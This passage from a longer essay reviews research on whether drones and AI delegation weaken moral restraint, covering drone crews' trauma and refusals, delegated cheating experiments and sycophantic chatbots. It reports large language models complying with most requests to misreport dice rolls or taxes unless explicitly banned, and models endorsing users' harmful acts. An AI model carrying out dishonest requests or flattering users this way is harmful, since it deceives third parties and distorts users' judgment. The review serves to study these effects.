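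The crews' actions are more informative than their feelings. Twenty-two crew members, more than a third of those Campo asked, said they had delayed or refused a strike because something seemed wrong. Four had opted out of a mission to avoid killing, and two of them hid it from their commanders. Campo also learned that the Air Force had taken at least ten people off flying duties in four years because of their aversion to killing. Grossman had reported finding no one who refused to kill at the longest range he considered, so these cases are a clear exception to his rule.

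### Which part of the work affected them

Dave Blair, a Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, argue that physical distance failed to protect people because cognitive distance is what counts. In a passage that Lee quotes, they say it shrinks as the picture gets sharper and the watching gets longer. Individual stories fit this well. The Intercept (2021) describes an interview by Wayne Phelps in which an intelligence analyst recalled watching a man be a normal father every day for six months and finding it hard when the strike came.

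Campo's figures do not fit it. Crew members who had tracked a target for a long time before killing him reacted no differently from those who hadn't, and all of them denied feeling any personal connection to the target. High-definition video didn't change their reactions either, although they noticed more gore.

Crews' reactions did depend on who else was in danger. Compared with a first strike, the odds of a negative emotional reaction were 3.0 times as high when friendly forces were at risk and 7.2 times as high when a strike killed or nearly killed someone the crew had not meant to hit. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a survey of 715 US drone personnel, also found that people were more likely to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if they had more often seen the enemy kill civilians or felt partly responsible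 for harm to bystanders.

A third team, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result for moral injury. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, they surveyed about 370 people and found that moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility. Ten Reaper operators interviewed about moral injury also mentioned poor psychological training and constant scrutiny, so the images don't fully explain it.

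Watching people for a long time may still affect crews, despite Campo's result on long tracking. Crews probably tracked people longest in planned strikes on known individuals, when they were surest of the target and had few surprises. A hurried first strike to save soldiers differs in several ways. In the planned strikes, sadness about a familiar man and confidence that he was the right target could have cancelled each other out.

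### Rates of post-traumatic stress

Clinical surveys should show if drone work is either harmless or devastating. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 people online for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, and 47 of them (4.3%) reported enough symptoms to meet the criteria for PTSD. The table lists that rate with others that researchers have compared it to.

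| Group | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone operators, 2014 | Symptoms in the past month | 4.3% |
| US Air Force drone personnel exposed to a traumatic event, 2019 | Symptoms that met the criteria | 6.15% |
| US Army drone operators | New cases within 24 months | 8.2% |
| US troops back from deployment | Estimates from several studies | 10–18% |
| US adults | Had the disorder within a given year | 3.5% |
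| US adults | Will have it at some point in their lives | 8.7% |

Chappelle and colleagues note that 4.3% is well below the lifetime risk for Americans, but lifetime risk is bound to be higher than the chance of having symptoms in a given month. The yearly figure for Americans, 3.5%, is a fairer comparison. It falls within the survey's margin of error (3.3% to 5.7%), so the operators may have been no better or worse off than other adults.

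The Army figure comes from a review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, which concludes that drone operators suffer PTSD at least as often as some combat troops. The review and the Air Force surveys disagree less than they seem to, because a count of new cases over two years can't be compared directly with a one-month snapshot. A small Israeli study, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), tested 41 operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the level for a diagnosis.

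About half of the operators Chappelle's team contacted did not respond. If none of them had symptoms, the true rate was about 2.1%, and if they were twice as likely to have symptoms as those who did respond, it was about 6.5%. The rate in military medical records is below 1%, presumably because many people with symptoms never see a doctor about them.

Operators who worked 51 hours a week or more were 2.4 times as likely to meet the symptom criteria as those who worked less. Sleep trouble was the most common complaint among all the operators, and shift work could cause it even in those who had not killed anyone.

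We can infer little about conscience from these rates. Few symptoms could mean that crews were resilient, that they had grown indifferent, or that they didn't want their employer to know. Symptoms don't prove compassion either, because a person can be ill from the work and also feel less for other people, including the ones on the screen. Of the 47 people who met the criteria, 29 felt emotionally numb or unable to have loving feelings for those close to them.

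### An experiment with ladybirds

None of this evidence can show that remoteness changes behaviour, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to kill from near or far. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues ran such an experiment with students and insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that 317 students saw a demonstration of a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds. Each student received ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill them all. The machine was fake and harmed no ladybirds.

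One group sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. Half of them believed the machine was in the same building, and half believed it was across the country. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those who operated it remotely, but the supposed distance made no significant difference among the remote students.

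The result counts against a simple version of Lee's argument, since the remote students had live video and still killed more. But Rutchick compared video with being in the room, while a drone crew's realistic alternative is a fast jet or a cruise missile, which lets the attacker see even less of the target. Killing by video may therefore be easier than killing in the same room but harder than killing from 25,000 feet.

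The size of the effect can't be assumed to carry over to war because, unlike the student with the ladybird, drone crews may watch a target's family and have lawyers, commanders and soldiers in danger to think about. The finding that physical distance itself hardly matters probably does carry over. An officer working from a screen in the next building may be as psychologically remote as one on another continent.

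### Does distress show that restraint survived?

All 111 people Campo interviewed rejected the comparison between drone work and a video game. This is good evidence that drone crews did not see their work that way, but it is much harder to say whether the work changed what they were willing to do.

In the model of approval from the first section, an officer who came to give harm half as much weight would strike when she was 91% sure of a target, instead of 95.2%. She would still think it terrible to kill a farmer by mistake, and she might have nightmares about it. An observer could tell from her distress that she still gave harm some weight, but not that the weight had halved.

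Refusals are better evidence of restraint, but British crews who refused a shot were following a strict rule, so they may have been showing obedience as much as conscience. Campo counted people who had ever refused, which can't show whether they refused less often over time. Showing that would require a record of how the same person responded to similar cases early and late in a career.

A few individual accounts come closer to showing changes that persist and carry over to other settings. A British crew member called Nige told Lee that killing had become "very, very normal" to him, and that he later looked back on this critically. That sounds more like adapting to a job than a lasting change in values. When Ken, another Reaper veteran, sees helicopter footage on a television police programme, his heart speeds up and he begins to plan a strike on whoever the camera is following. This habit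 has outlasted the job and spread to a new setting, but it is a habit of attention, and nothing in his account suggests that he would want to harm the person.

None of Lee's interviewees regretted a particular strike, although one had taken part in the accidental killing of four civilians. Lee thinks this may be because they could refuse shots they would have regretted. The interviews are also compatible with an explanation from Bandura's theory, that people justify what they have already done.

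Who took part and who interviewed them also affect the findings. Campo was a fellow officer, and some squadrons put particular crew members on his schedule. Lee is a former Royal Air Force chaplain who describes himself as a cautious advocate of armed drones. Interviewees may have told both men what they thought a good professional ought to feel. But people with something painful to say may have been more willing to talk.

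A bigger problem is that surveys of serving crews miss the people who have left. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that personnel with the most morally injurious experiences may be more likely to leave, in which case these surveys would understate the distress. Departures can also make those who remain look more callous. In a squadron of 100 where half the people refuse 30% of doubtful strikes and half refuse 10%, the overall refusal rate is 20%. If half of the more reluctant people leave and nobody replaces them, the rate drops to about 17%, and the result for the people under the drones is the same as if some of the crew had changed.

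### From watching a person to approving a list

None of these studies included officers who approve targets selected by software. Like drone crews, these officers kill through a screen, but we can only infer whether their consciences would hold up as well as the crews' apparently did. The answer depends on which features of drone work kept the crews engaged and whether the officers' job shares them.

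The closest parallel to a machine-made list in the drone literature is the "signature strike", in which the US killed unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Bandura called this "death by profiling" and warned that profiles tend to flag too many innocent people. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 500 of them fighters, even a profile that picked out 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else would list 450 fighters and 995 other people, so only 31% of those listed would be fighters.

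Now suppose a crew watches each person on the list for a day, clears nine in ten of the innocent people and wrongly clears one fighter in twenty. About 81% of the people left on the list are fighters. That is still too low for our officer, but the watching has removed almost 900 innocent people. It does this even if the crew feels nothing for them, so Campo's finding that long tracking did not change emotional reactions is no reason to stop it. An officer who sees only a name, a score and a short clip has to rely on the software for most of what a crew would have found out for itself, and a long list leaves her less time for each name.

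Seeing the aftermath may matter more for the officer's values. Harm to bystanders produced the strongest reactions in several of the studies, and drone crews learned of it because their aircraft often stayed overhead for hours. Maven lets an officer watch the effects of a strike, but if she moves on to the next target while someone else assesses the damage, she may never find out that she approved a mistake. She would then feel less distress but also have less reason to become more careful.

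A British Reaper pilot also bears responsibility for each shot. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, can refuse an authorised shot, and can divert a missile in flight if a civilian walks into the blast area. An officer who approves one step in a longer process may feel less responsible, particularly if the interface acts as a moral buffer between the officer and the consequences.

But emotional engagement does not always lead to restraint. Reaper crews watched beheadings they could not stop, and one crew member, Ross, told Lee that the strikes that caused problems were the ones that didn't happen, because the threat was still there. Someone who has just watched soldiers come under fire has a strong motive to shoot. An officer with a list is also spared that pressure and may in some cases judge more coolly than a crew would.

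An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give trained officers the same set of simulated targets, some wrong, and randomly assign them to see only the list entry or to watch an hour of surveillance first. Half of each group would then see the results of the strikes they approved. If watching mainly supplies evidence, those who watched should reject more of the wrong targets but no more of the right ones. If the aftermath affects how much weight officers give to harm, those who saw it should demand more certainty in the next set, even when the researchers tell them the exact odds.

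## Do people show less moral restraint when an AI acts for them?

An operator who gives software a goal and lets it determine the method may know much less about what she is authorising than an officer who approves a particular strike. For example, a lending manager who would never write a rule that rejects applicants from poor neighbourhoods can get the same result without ordering it. She can tell her software to cut defaults as far as possible, suspect that it will reject those applicants, and decide not to check.

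Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, explain why delegating to an AI could weaken moral restraint, the holding back from a harmful or dishonest act that would pay. People often pass up dishonest gains because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or to have others see them that way. Giving an AI a vague instruction lets them take the gain and still see themselves as honest. One of the paper's examples is a ride-hailing algorithm, told to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate so that an artificial shortage would push up fares. Probably nobody at the company had explicitly asked for that.

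### How an interface can become a moral buffer

Before today's AI, Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that software can act as a moral buffer because it adds doubt about who made the decision. The idea overlaps with Bandura's moral disengagement, which is a psychological process. A buffer is a feature of the equipment or procedure that makes it easier to disengage.

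Her clearest example is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors to consult it and then decide for themselves. But if its estimates keep proving right, overworked staff may start to treat them as decisions, and a doctor can then tell herself that the computer turned off the life support. Doctors generally thought the tool predicted well for groups of patients but not for individuals, so a doctor who evaded responsibility by deferring to it could also be wrong about the patient.

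Cummings argues that several features of an interface could have this effect. When automation does a lot but shows little of what it is doing, people begin to treat it as an independent agent. Airline pilots, for example, asked of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" A light-hearted design may also contribute. One program for planning military missions had a cheerful dog as its help feature, which Cummings thought was the wrong way to make lethal work less stressful.

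Cummings also argued that physical distance matters, citing Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which a researcher told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they could not.

Milgram's participants took their orders from a human, though, and Cummings ran no experiment of her own. Later research on whether AI makes people feel less responsible, including the studies with the drone simulation and the bank-lending story, has produced mixed results. Köbis and colleagues gave people a reason to cheat and looked at what they did.

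### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes 13 experiments in four studies, with more than 8,000 participants in total. Many of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, ten times, earning one cent per point. The ten rolls always added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Although participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

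In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 American adults either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll in person | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose past reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
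| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people took the same test, but those with a program could choose whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more users. Those who delegated were about as honest as those in the first study. A vaguer method seems to have made cheating easier for many people, but few seem to have delegated for that reason. Across the two studies, between 84% and 88% of the people who used the dial asked for at least some cheating.

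The dial figure is hard to interpret because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would count as a cheat 86% of the time, almost exactly the share the researchers found. Random choice can't be the explanation, because it would put only one person in seven at maximum profit, and according to the institute's statement, between a third and a half of people cheated to the full. Still, some people who chose a middle setting may have been compromising between two respectable-sounding aims without thinking of it as lying. The main results held, though, when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

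The four groups in the first study were randomly assigned, so they must have started with roughly the same values, and using a dial for a few minutes is unlikely to have changed them. In the model of approval from the first section, the difference in their behavior looks like a change in *r*, the share of responsibility a person feels, and not in *H*, the weight she gives to the wrong.

Deniability doesn't explain everything. A participant who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has ordered a lie almost as plainly as possible, yet honesty still fell from 95% to 75% among people who gave their instructions as rules. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps writing a rule once feels less like lying than misreporting each roll yourself. The idea of a moral buffer fits how participants behaved, but their answers to questions about guilt and responsibility don't confirm it, because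 the researchers could find no clear interpretation of them.

### Asking a person or a chatbot to cheat

People now give AI instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a colleague, so the two can be compared directly. In the third study, 390 participants each wrote two instructions for reporting dice rolls on their behalf, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Judging by what the writers said they had wanted, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

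The fourth study replaced the dice task with tax reporting. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it. The tax went to the Red Cross, which participants on the whole strongly supported, so cheating now took money from a charity. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human agent. If delegating in plain words loosens restraint, most of the effect seems to come from having an agent at all, and little from the agent being a machine.

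A supplementary study suggests a larger difference. When participants chose an agent by its record of past dice reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The agents' compliance differed much more than the requests did. Another 975 people acted as agents in the dice task and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the instruction's writer had wanted. When an instruction asked for full cheating ("please cheat for the maximum", in one example), people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the institute's statement. Participants had written 780 instructions, 110 of which asked for full cheating. At those rates, people would carry out about 46 of the 110 and GPT-4 about 102, although the instructions were no more dishonest for one kind of agent than for the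 other.

In the tax task, human agents fully carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and machine agents 61%. Köbis and colleagues' chart of the results shows that both kinds of agent declared the whole income in 35% of these cases, while people declared part of it in another 39% and machines in only 4%. So the human agents weren't more likely than the machines to be completely honest, but when they cheated, they often cheated less than they had been asked to.

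A human subordinate can therefore limit the damage from a manager's bad order. An employer who replaces that subordinate with software loses this check, even if the manager's values never change. These experiments may exaggerate how strong the check is in a real workplace, because the human agents were strangers recruited online, with no boss to disappoint and no job to lose. They lost a small bonus at most by refusing. In Milgram's experiments, about 65% of people obeyed the researcher's orders when the victim was out of sight.

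### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. They gave the most dishonest dice instructions to GPT-4 and three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. With no warning added, Llama complied with 79% of the requests and each of the others with 98%.

The researchers then added one of three guardrail messages. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt (the background text a company uses to set up a model) or at the end of the user's instruction.

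GPT-4 refused most of the time with each of the six combinations. The three newer models still cheated in most cases with five of the combinations, and stopped only when the outright ban came at the end of the user's instruction. In the tax task, all four models were more cautious from the start but still complied more often than not. The ban in the user's instruction again worked best. Milder messages in the same place also produced mostly honest reports, except from Llama.

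This result is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on guardrails, because a person who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to her own request, and a company that adds one automatically has to foresee each kind of cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may comply more or less often.

A guardrail restrains the AI without changing what the person wants. It might also restrain the person, because after a refusal they would have to ask explicitly and would lose the deniability that made the request comfortable. The experiments couldn't show this, because the researchers passed finished instructions to the models and the participants who wrote them had no chance to try again.

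### When the AI suggests it

The idea of cheating can also come from an AI adviser rather than the person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Leib and others in which people lied more for money after reading AI-written advice that favoured dishonesty. They followed such advice about as often whether it came from AI or a person, and felt that they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree in both cases.

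Advice to be honest was much less effective. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic advice can encourage dishonesty but largely fails to promote honesty. Perhaps people who were tempted to lie wanted permission, which advice to be honest didn't give them. Or perhaps most people who would listen to such advice were already honest. Under either explanation, the advice could change people's behaviour without changing their values.

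How much such permission helps someone depends partly on whether other people accept it as an excuse. Leib and colleagues tested this with real money. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 American evaluators learned what each decision-maker had chosen and any advice they had read. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

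Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 when the advice had recommended selfishness and 6.12 when it had recommended generosity. The source of the advice made no significant difference. After selfish advice, for example, evaluators spent 4.33 points if it came from GPT-4 and 4.35 if it came from a person.

Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, from about 16 points to about 13. That benefit is modest compared with the 40 points that selfish decision-makers gained by not choosing the generous option, and they came out ahead with or without advice.

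Evaluators held a selfish person more responsible if she had followed an AI's advice than if she had followed a human's, but they didn't punish her more. An operator could reasonably conclude that saying "the system recommended it" protects her from punishment about as well as saying "my colleague recommended it". She might get less sympathy if people knew she had gone looking for a system that would recommend what she already wanted, but this experiment didn't test that.

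### Programming a car in advance

In other experiments, with 1,225 volunteers, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people behaved better when a machine acted for them. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reported in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected people to be more selfish when they acted through machines.

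Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Over ten rounds, ninety-six people, each playing with three others, decided whether to turn on the air conditioning when their simulated car stopped. The choice was a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by turning it on but everyone does worse if they all do. Half decided in the moment and half programmed an autonomous car beforehand. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

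Further experiments suggested that people who programmed the car cooperated more because they paid less attention to the small, immediate reward. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, they remained more cooperative even when they could reprogram the car during the game, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars.

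*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants faced a shared risk that they could reduce by contributing to a common effort. They cooperated more, and their groups succeeded more often, when artificial agents played on their behalf, although they expected agents to contribute less than people would. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

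Timing is probably part of the reason that acting through a machine makes people more generous in these games but less honest with dice. Air conditioning is most tempting when you are sitting in a hot car, and someone who decides beforehand escapes much of that temptation. A few cents for a false dice report are about equally tempting at any moment, so deciding early does less to reduce the temptation.

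The instructions also differed in how vague they could be. A person programming the air conditioning had to choose on or off, and couldn't ask for "maximum comfort" and leave the rest to the car. The people with the dial could, in effect, set a similarly vague goal. The dice players also had little room to improve, because 95% of them were honest without a machine, whereas people in a social dilemma usually start out far less cooperative than that.

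In the tax task, cheating took money from the Red Cross, and about 22% of the instructions still asked for it. So who gets hurt may not fully explain the difference between the game, where air conditioning hurts the other players, and the dice task, where a false report costs only the researchers a few cents.

None of this explains why the people who wrote explicit rules for the dice task became less honest, even though they decided in advance and in definite terms, as de Melo's participants did. To find out, someone would have to vary the timing of the decision and the vagueness of the instructions separately in the same task.

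For an officer who directs targeting software, the form of the instruction could matter a good deal. If she writes down before an operation how sure she must be of a target and how many bystanders she is willing to put at risk, she is in much the same position as the people who programmed the car, and she may set a stricter limit than she would keep to while soldiers were under fire. If she instead turns a dial towards "more targets", she is closer to the people who cheated at dice. Neither set of experiments involved killing, so this is a guess about how the results would carry over, but it gives a reason to prefer written limits to vague goals.

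### Does the effect outlast the delegation?

In these experiments, people showed less restraint while they were delegating or just after they had read advice. Their values may not have drifted. A manager who cheats through a dial in the morning may be as honest as ever when she fills in her own expenses in the afternoon.

The tax study came closest to testing whether delegating to a machine makes people less honest in general. Each participant declared income themselves, through a machine and through a human agent, in random order. If delegating to a machine had this effect, people who delegated first should have cheated more when they later declared their own income. Köbis and colleagues found no effect of order. But the tasks were only minutes apart, and each participant wrote just one instruction for each agent, so the result can't rule out a change in someone who delegates every day for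 a year. The team describes no follow-up.

In both the dice and the tax study, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, or making it the default, but many employees whose work now runs through AI will not have that choice.

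An organisation could also become less honest without any of its members becoming less honest, just as a drone squadron can refuse fewer strikes once its more reluctant members leave. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. Nobody's preferences change during an interaction, but the payoffs affect which preferences spread through the population over time. In the model, a moral AI can increase cooperation at first but eventually make cooperative people rarer, which reduces the demand for moral AI. The model contains no data on real workplaces, but something similar could happen in a bank if managers who set vague goals get better results and are promoted.

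## Does working with AI change what people think is right?

A person who uses AI to cheat may still believe that cheating is wrong. If AI changed that belief, the effect could carry over to work she does without AI. To look for such changes, some researchers have asked people how they judge something they did, and others have asked what they believe about morality in general. The answers to these two questions can differ. For example, a manager who shouted at a colleague may later decide that she was in the right. This is value drift if she decided it because she no longer minds shouting at people, but not if she learned something new about the quarrel or someone flattered her.

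### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The best-controlled experiments concern sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Sometimes this requires contradicting what the user says. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with her but affirms what she did.

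Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

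The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, which makes a relative increase impossible to calculate. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice, and human advisers endorsed 39%. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no explicit side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly 670, about a tenth of the total, which is still a lot for acts such as forging signatures.

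Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

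| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, flattered compared with criticised | Willingness to repair, flattered compared with criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

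The live chat is the closest to ordinary use. According to the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues first showed people four examples of common conflicts and asked whether they could recall something similar. They looked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to spare participants distress and partly so that opinions could change. Each participant then exchanged eight rounds of messages with the chatbot. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

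Calculated from the percentages, average willingness to repair was about 4.9 after a critical chat and 4.4 after a flattering one, which is still above the middle of the scale. The two groups differed more in the letters they wrote to the other person. About 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones. But Cheng and colleagues treat the letters as an exploratory measure, and participants did not have to act on what they wrote for the experiment.

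The flattery seems to have influenced people more in imagined conflicts than in real ones. This resembles the experiments on automation bias, where people deferred to the machine most when they had the least to check it against. People who had lived through a quarrel could check the flattery against their memory of the other person, while people reading about an imaginary quarrel had only the text.

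The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from flattery. They compared a chatbot that took people's side with one that disapproved, and the disapproving one could have caused part of the difference by making people feel worse about themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. A comparison group that rated its own conduct without talking to a chatbot would have shown which version changed people's ratings more.

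A friendly tone or a label saying the reply came from an AI did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so a warning that a reply comes from an AI may do little to reduce its influence on an operator who thinks software is neutral.

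### What the flattering replies left out

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies work by narrowing the user's attention. These replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Earlier research found that people focused on themselves are less inclined to make amends. A manager deciding whether to apologise for shouting at a colleague has to picture what it was like for the colleague, and a reply that discusses only her own stress and good intentions doesn't help her do that.

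This part of the analysis was also exploratory. It showed what the replies contained, but not what participants were thinking about when they gave their ratings. To test the explanation, researchers could have one group read a reply that took their side but described the other person's feelings at length, and another group read a reply that blamed them without mentioning those feelings. If the effect comes from leaving out the other person's viewpoint, the first group should be more willing to apologise.

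If the explanation is right, flattery can reduce moral restraint without any value drift. In the model of approval from the first section, a flattered person may give harm the same weight, *H*, as before but leave part of the harm out of the sum. A friend who asked "But how is he taking it?" could prompt her to include it.

The experiments cannot settle this because participants gave their ratings right after a single reply or chat. Nobody tested persistence by asking them again a week later, or carry-over by having them judge a different matter on their own. A simple carry-over test would ask participants to judge a stranger's quarrel with much the same facts as their own. They would excuse the stranger too if their standards had loosened, but not if they had only come to think better of themselves.

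Participants still preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Their willingness to return matters even if the effect of one chat wears off by the next morning. Such a brief effect isn't value drift, but a person who returned every day with her grievances would behave much as if her values had changed for as long as she kept returning.

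### Moral relativism at work

Two management papers come closer to the idea of value drift because they deal with people's general view of morality. In *The ethical costs of artificial intelligence*, Zhao, He and Guan (2026) propose that using AI at work makes employees more inclined towards moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on culture or circumstances and that no moral rule holds for everyone. They tested this in two experiments and a three-wave survey with Chinese and American employees. The results supported a chain in which AI use leads to relativism, which then leads to both workplace deviance (conduct that breaks an employer's norms) and more lenient judgments of other people's wrongdoing. The chain was stronger among employees with a low moral identity, for whom being moral is a smaller part of how they see themselves.

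*The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, by He, Ni and colleagues, makes a similar argument about leaders who manage people and AI together. Their summary, *Beyond Efficiency*, from the Journal of Management Studies, gives the example of a hotel manager who sends robots on routine deliveries and keeps human staff for conversations with guests. The researchers argue that she applies standards like fairness and empathy to the staff, but efficiency and accuracy to the robots. Switching between the two, they say, teaches her that rules depend on context, which makes it easier to make an exception for herself. The team ran four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a multi-wave field survey, and reports that the results consistently supported this argument. Leaders who strongly preferred clear and definite answers were less affected.

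The mechanism is open to doubt. A manager who wants the robot to be fast and the receptionist to be kind may simply expect different things from tools and people, rather than follow two moral codes. Managers also had to trade efficiency against fairness long before they had AI. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Guohua He and Puchu Zhao worked on both.

Relativism is a belief about morality, and a relativist may care as much as anyone about not hurting people. It could still weaken a person's restraint by leading her to think that acts she had ruled out altogether may be acceptable in some circumstances. A simple measure of how much she cares about others would not detect this change. An employee who changed in this way would behave as before on most days, and then one day accept a reason for falsifying a report that she would once have refused to consider.

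Zhao and colleagues' finding about lenient judgments of other people is the closest this research comes to testing whether the effects of AI use carry over to other activities. An employee who uses AI to write reports and then forgives a colleague's dishonesty has brought an attitude from one activity into another. Repeated surveys of people who keep using AI can't show whether the relativism would fade if they stopped. Testing that would require some employees to stop using AI, as in the staggered trials that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

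### What a chain of correlations can prove

Both papers rely on mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Write *X* for AI use, *M* for moral relativism and *Y* for misconduct. The analysis fits two equations:

*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *bM* + *c*′*X* + error

The product *ab* is the part of the effect that runs through relativism, and *c*′ is the rest. If an experiment assigns AI use at random, *a* measures the causal effect of AI use on relativism. But unless the experiment also assigns relativism at random, *b* may reflect other factors that make people both more relativist and readier to break rules. In a survey, *a* may likewise reflect other factors that influence both AI use and relativism.

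A hypothetical company shows how misleading this can be. It has two offices of 100 people each. In the first, staff work under heavy pressure, and 60 use AI daily, 60 lean towards relativism and 60 cut corners. In the second, which is relaxed, each of those figures is 20. Within each office, the three things are unrelated, so AI users are no more likely than non-users to be relativists. But when a researcher pools the two offices, 50% of AI users are relativists, compared with 33% of non-users. Among the AI users, 56% of relativists cut corners, compared with 44% of the rest. A mediation analysis would link AI use to relativism and relativism to cutting corners, though the difference in pressure accounts for both links.

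Surveying people in waves lets researchers measure AI use before misconduct, which rules out some mistakes, but it doesn't account for pressure that lasts for months and affects every wave. The experiments in both papers are more convincing about the first link. To test the second, researchers could make some people more relativist without using AI, for instance by having them read a persuasive essay, and see whether their conduct got worse.

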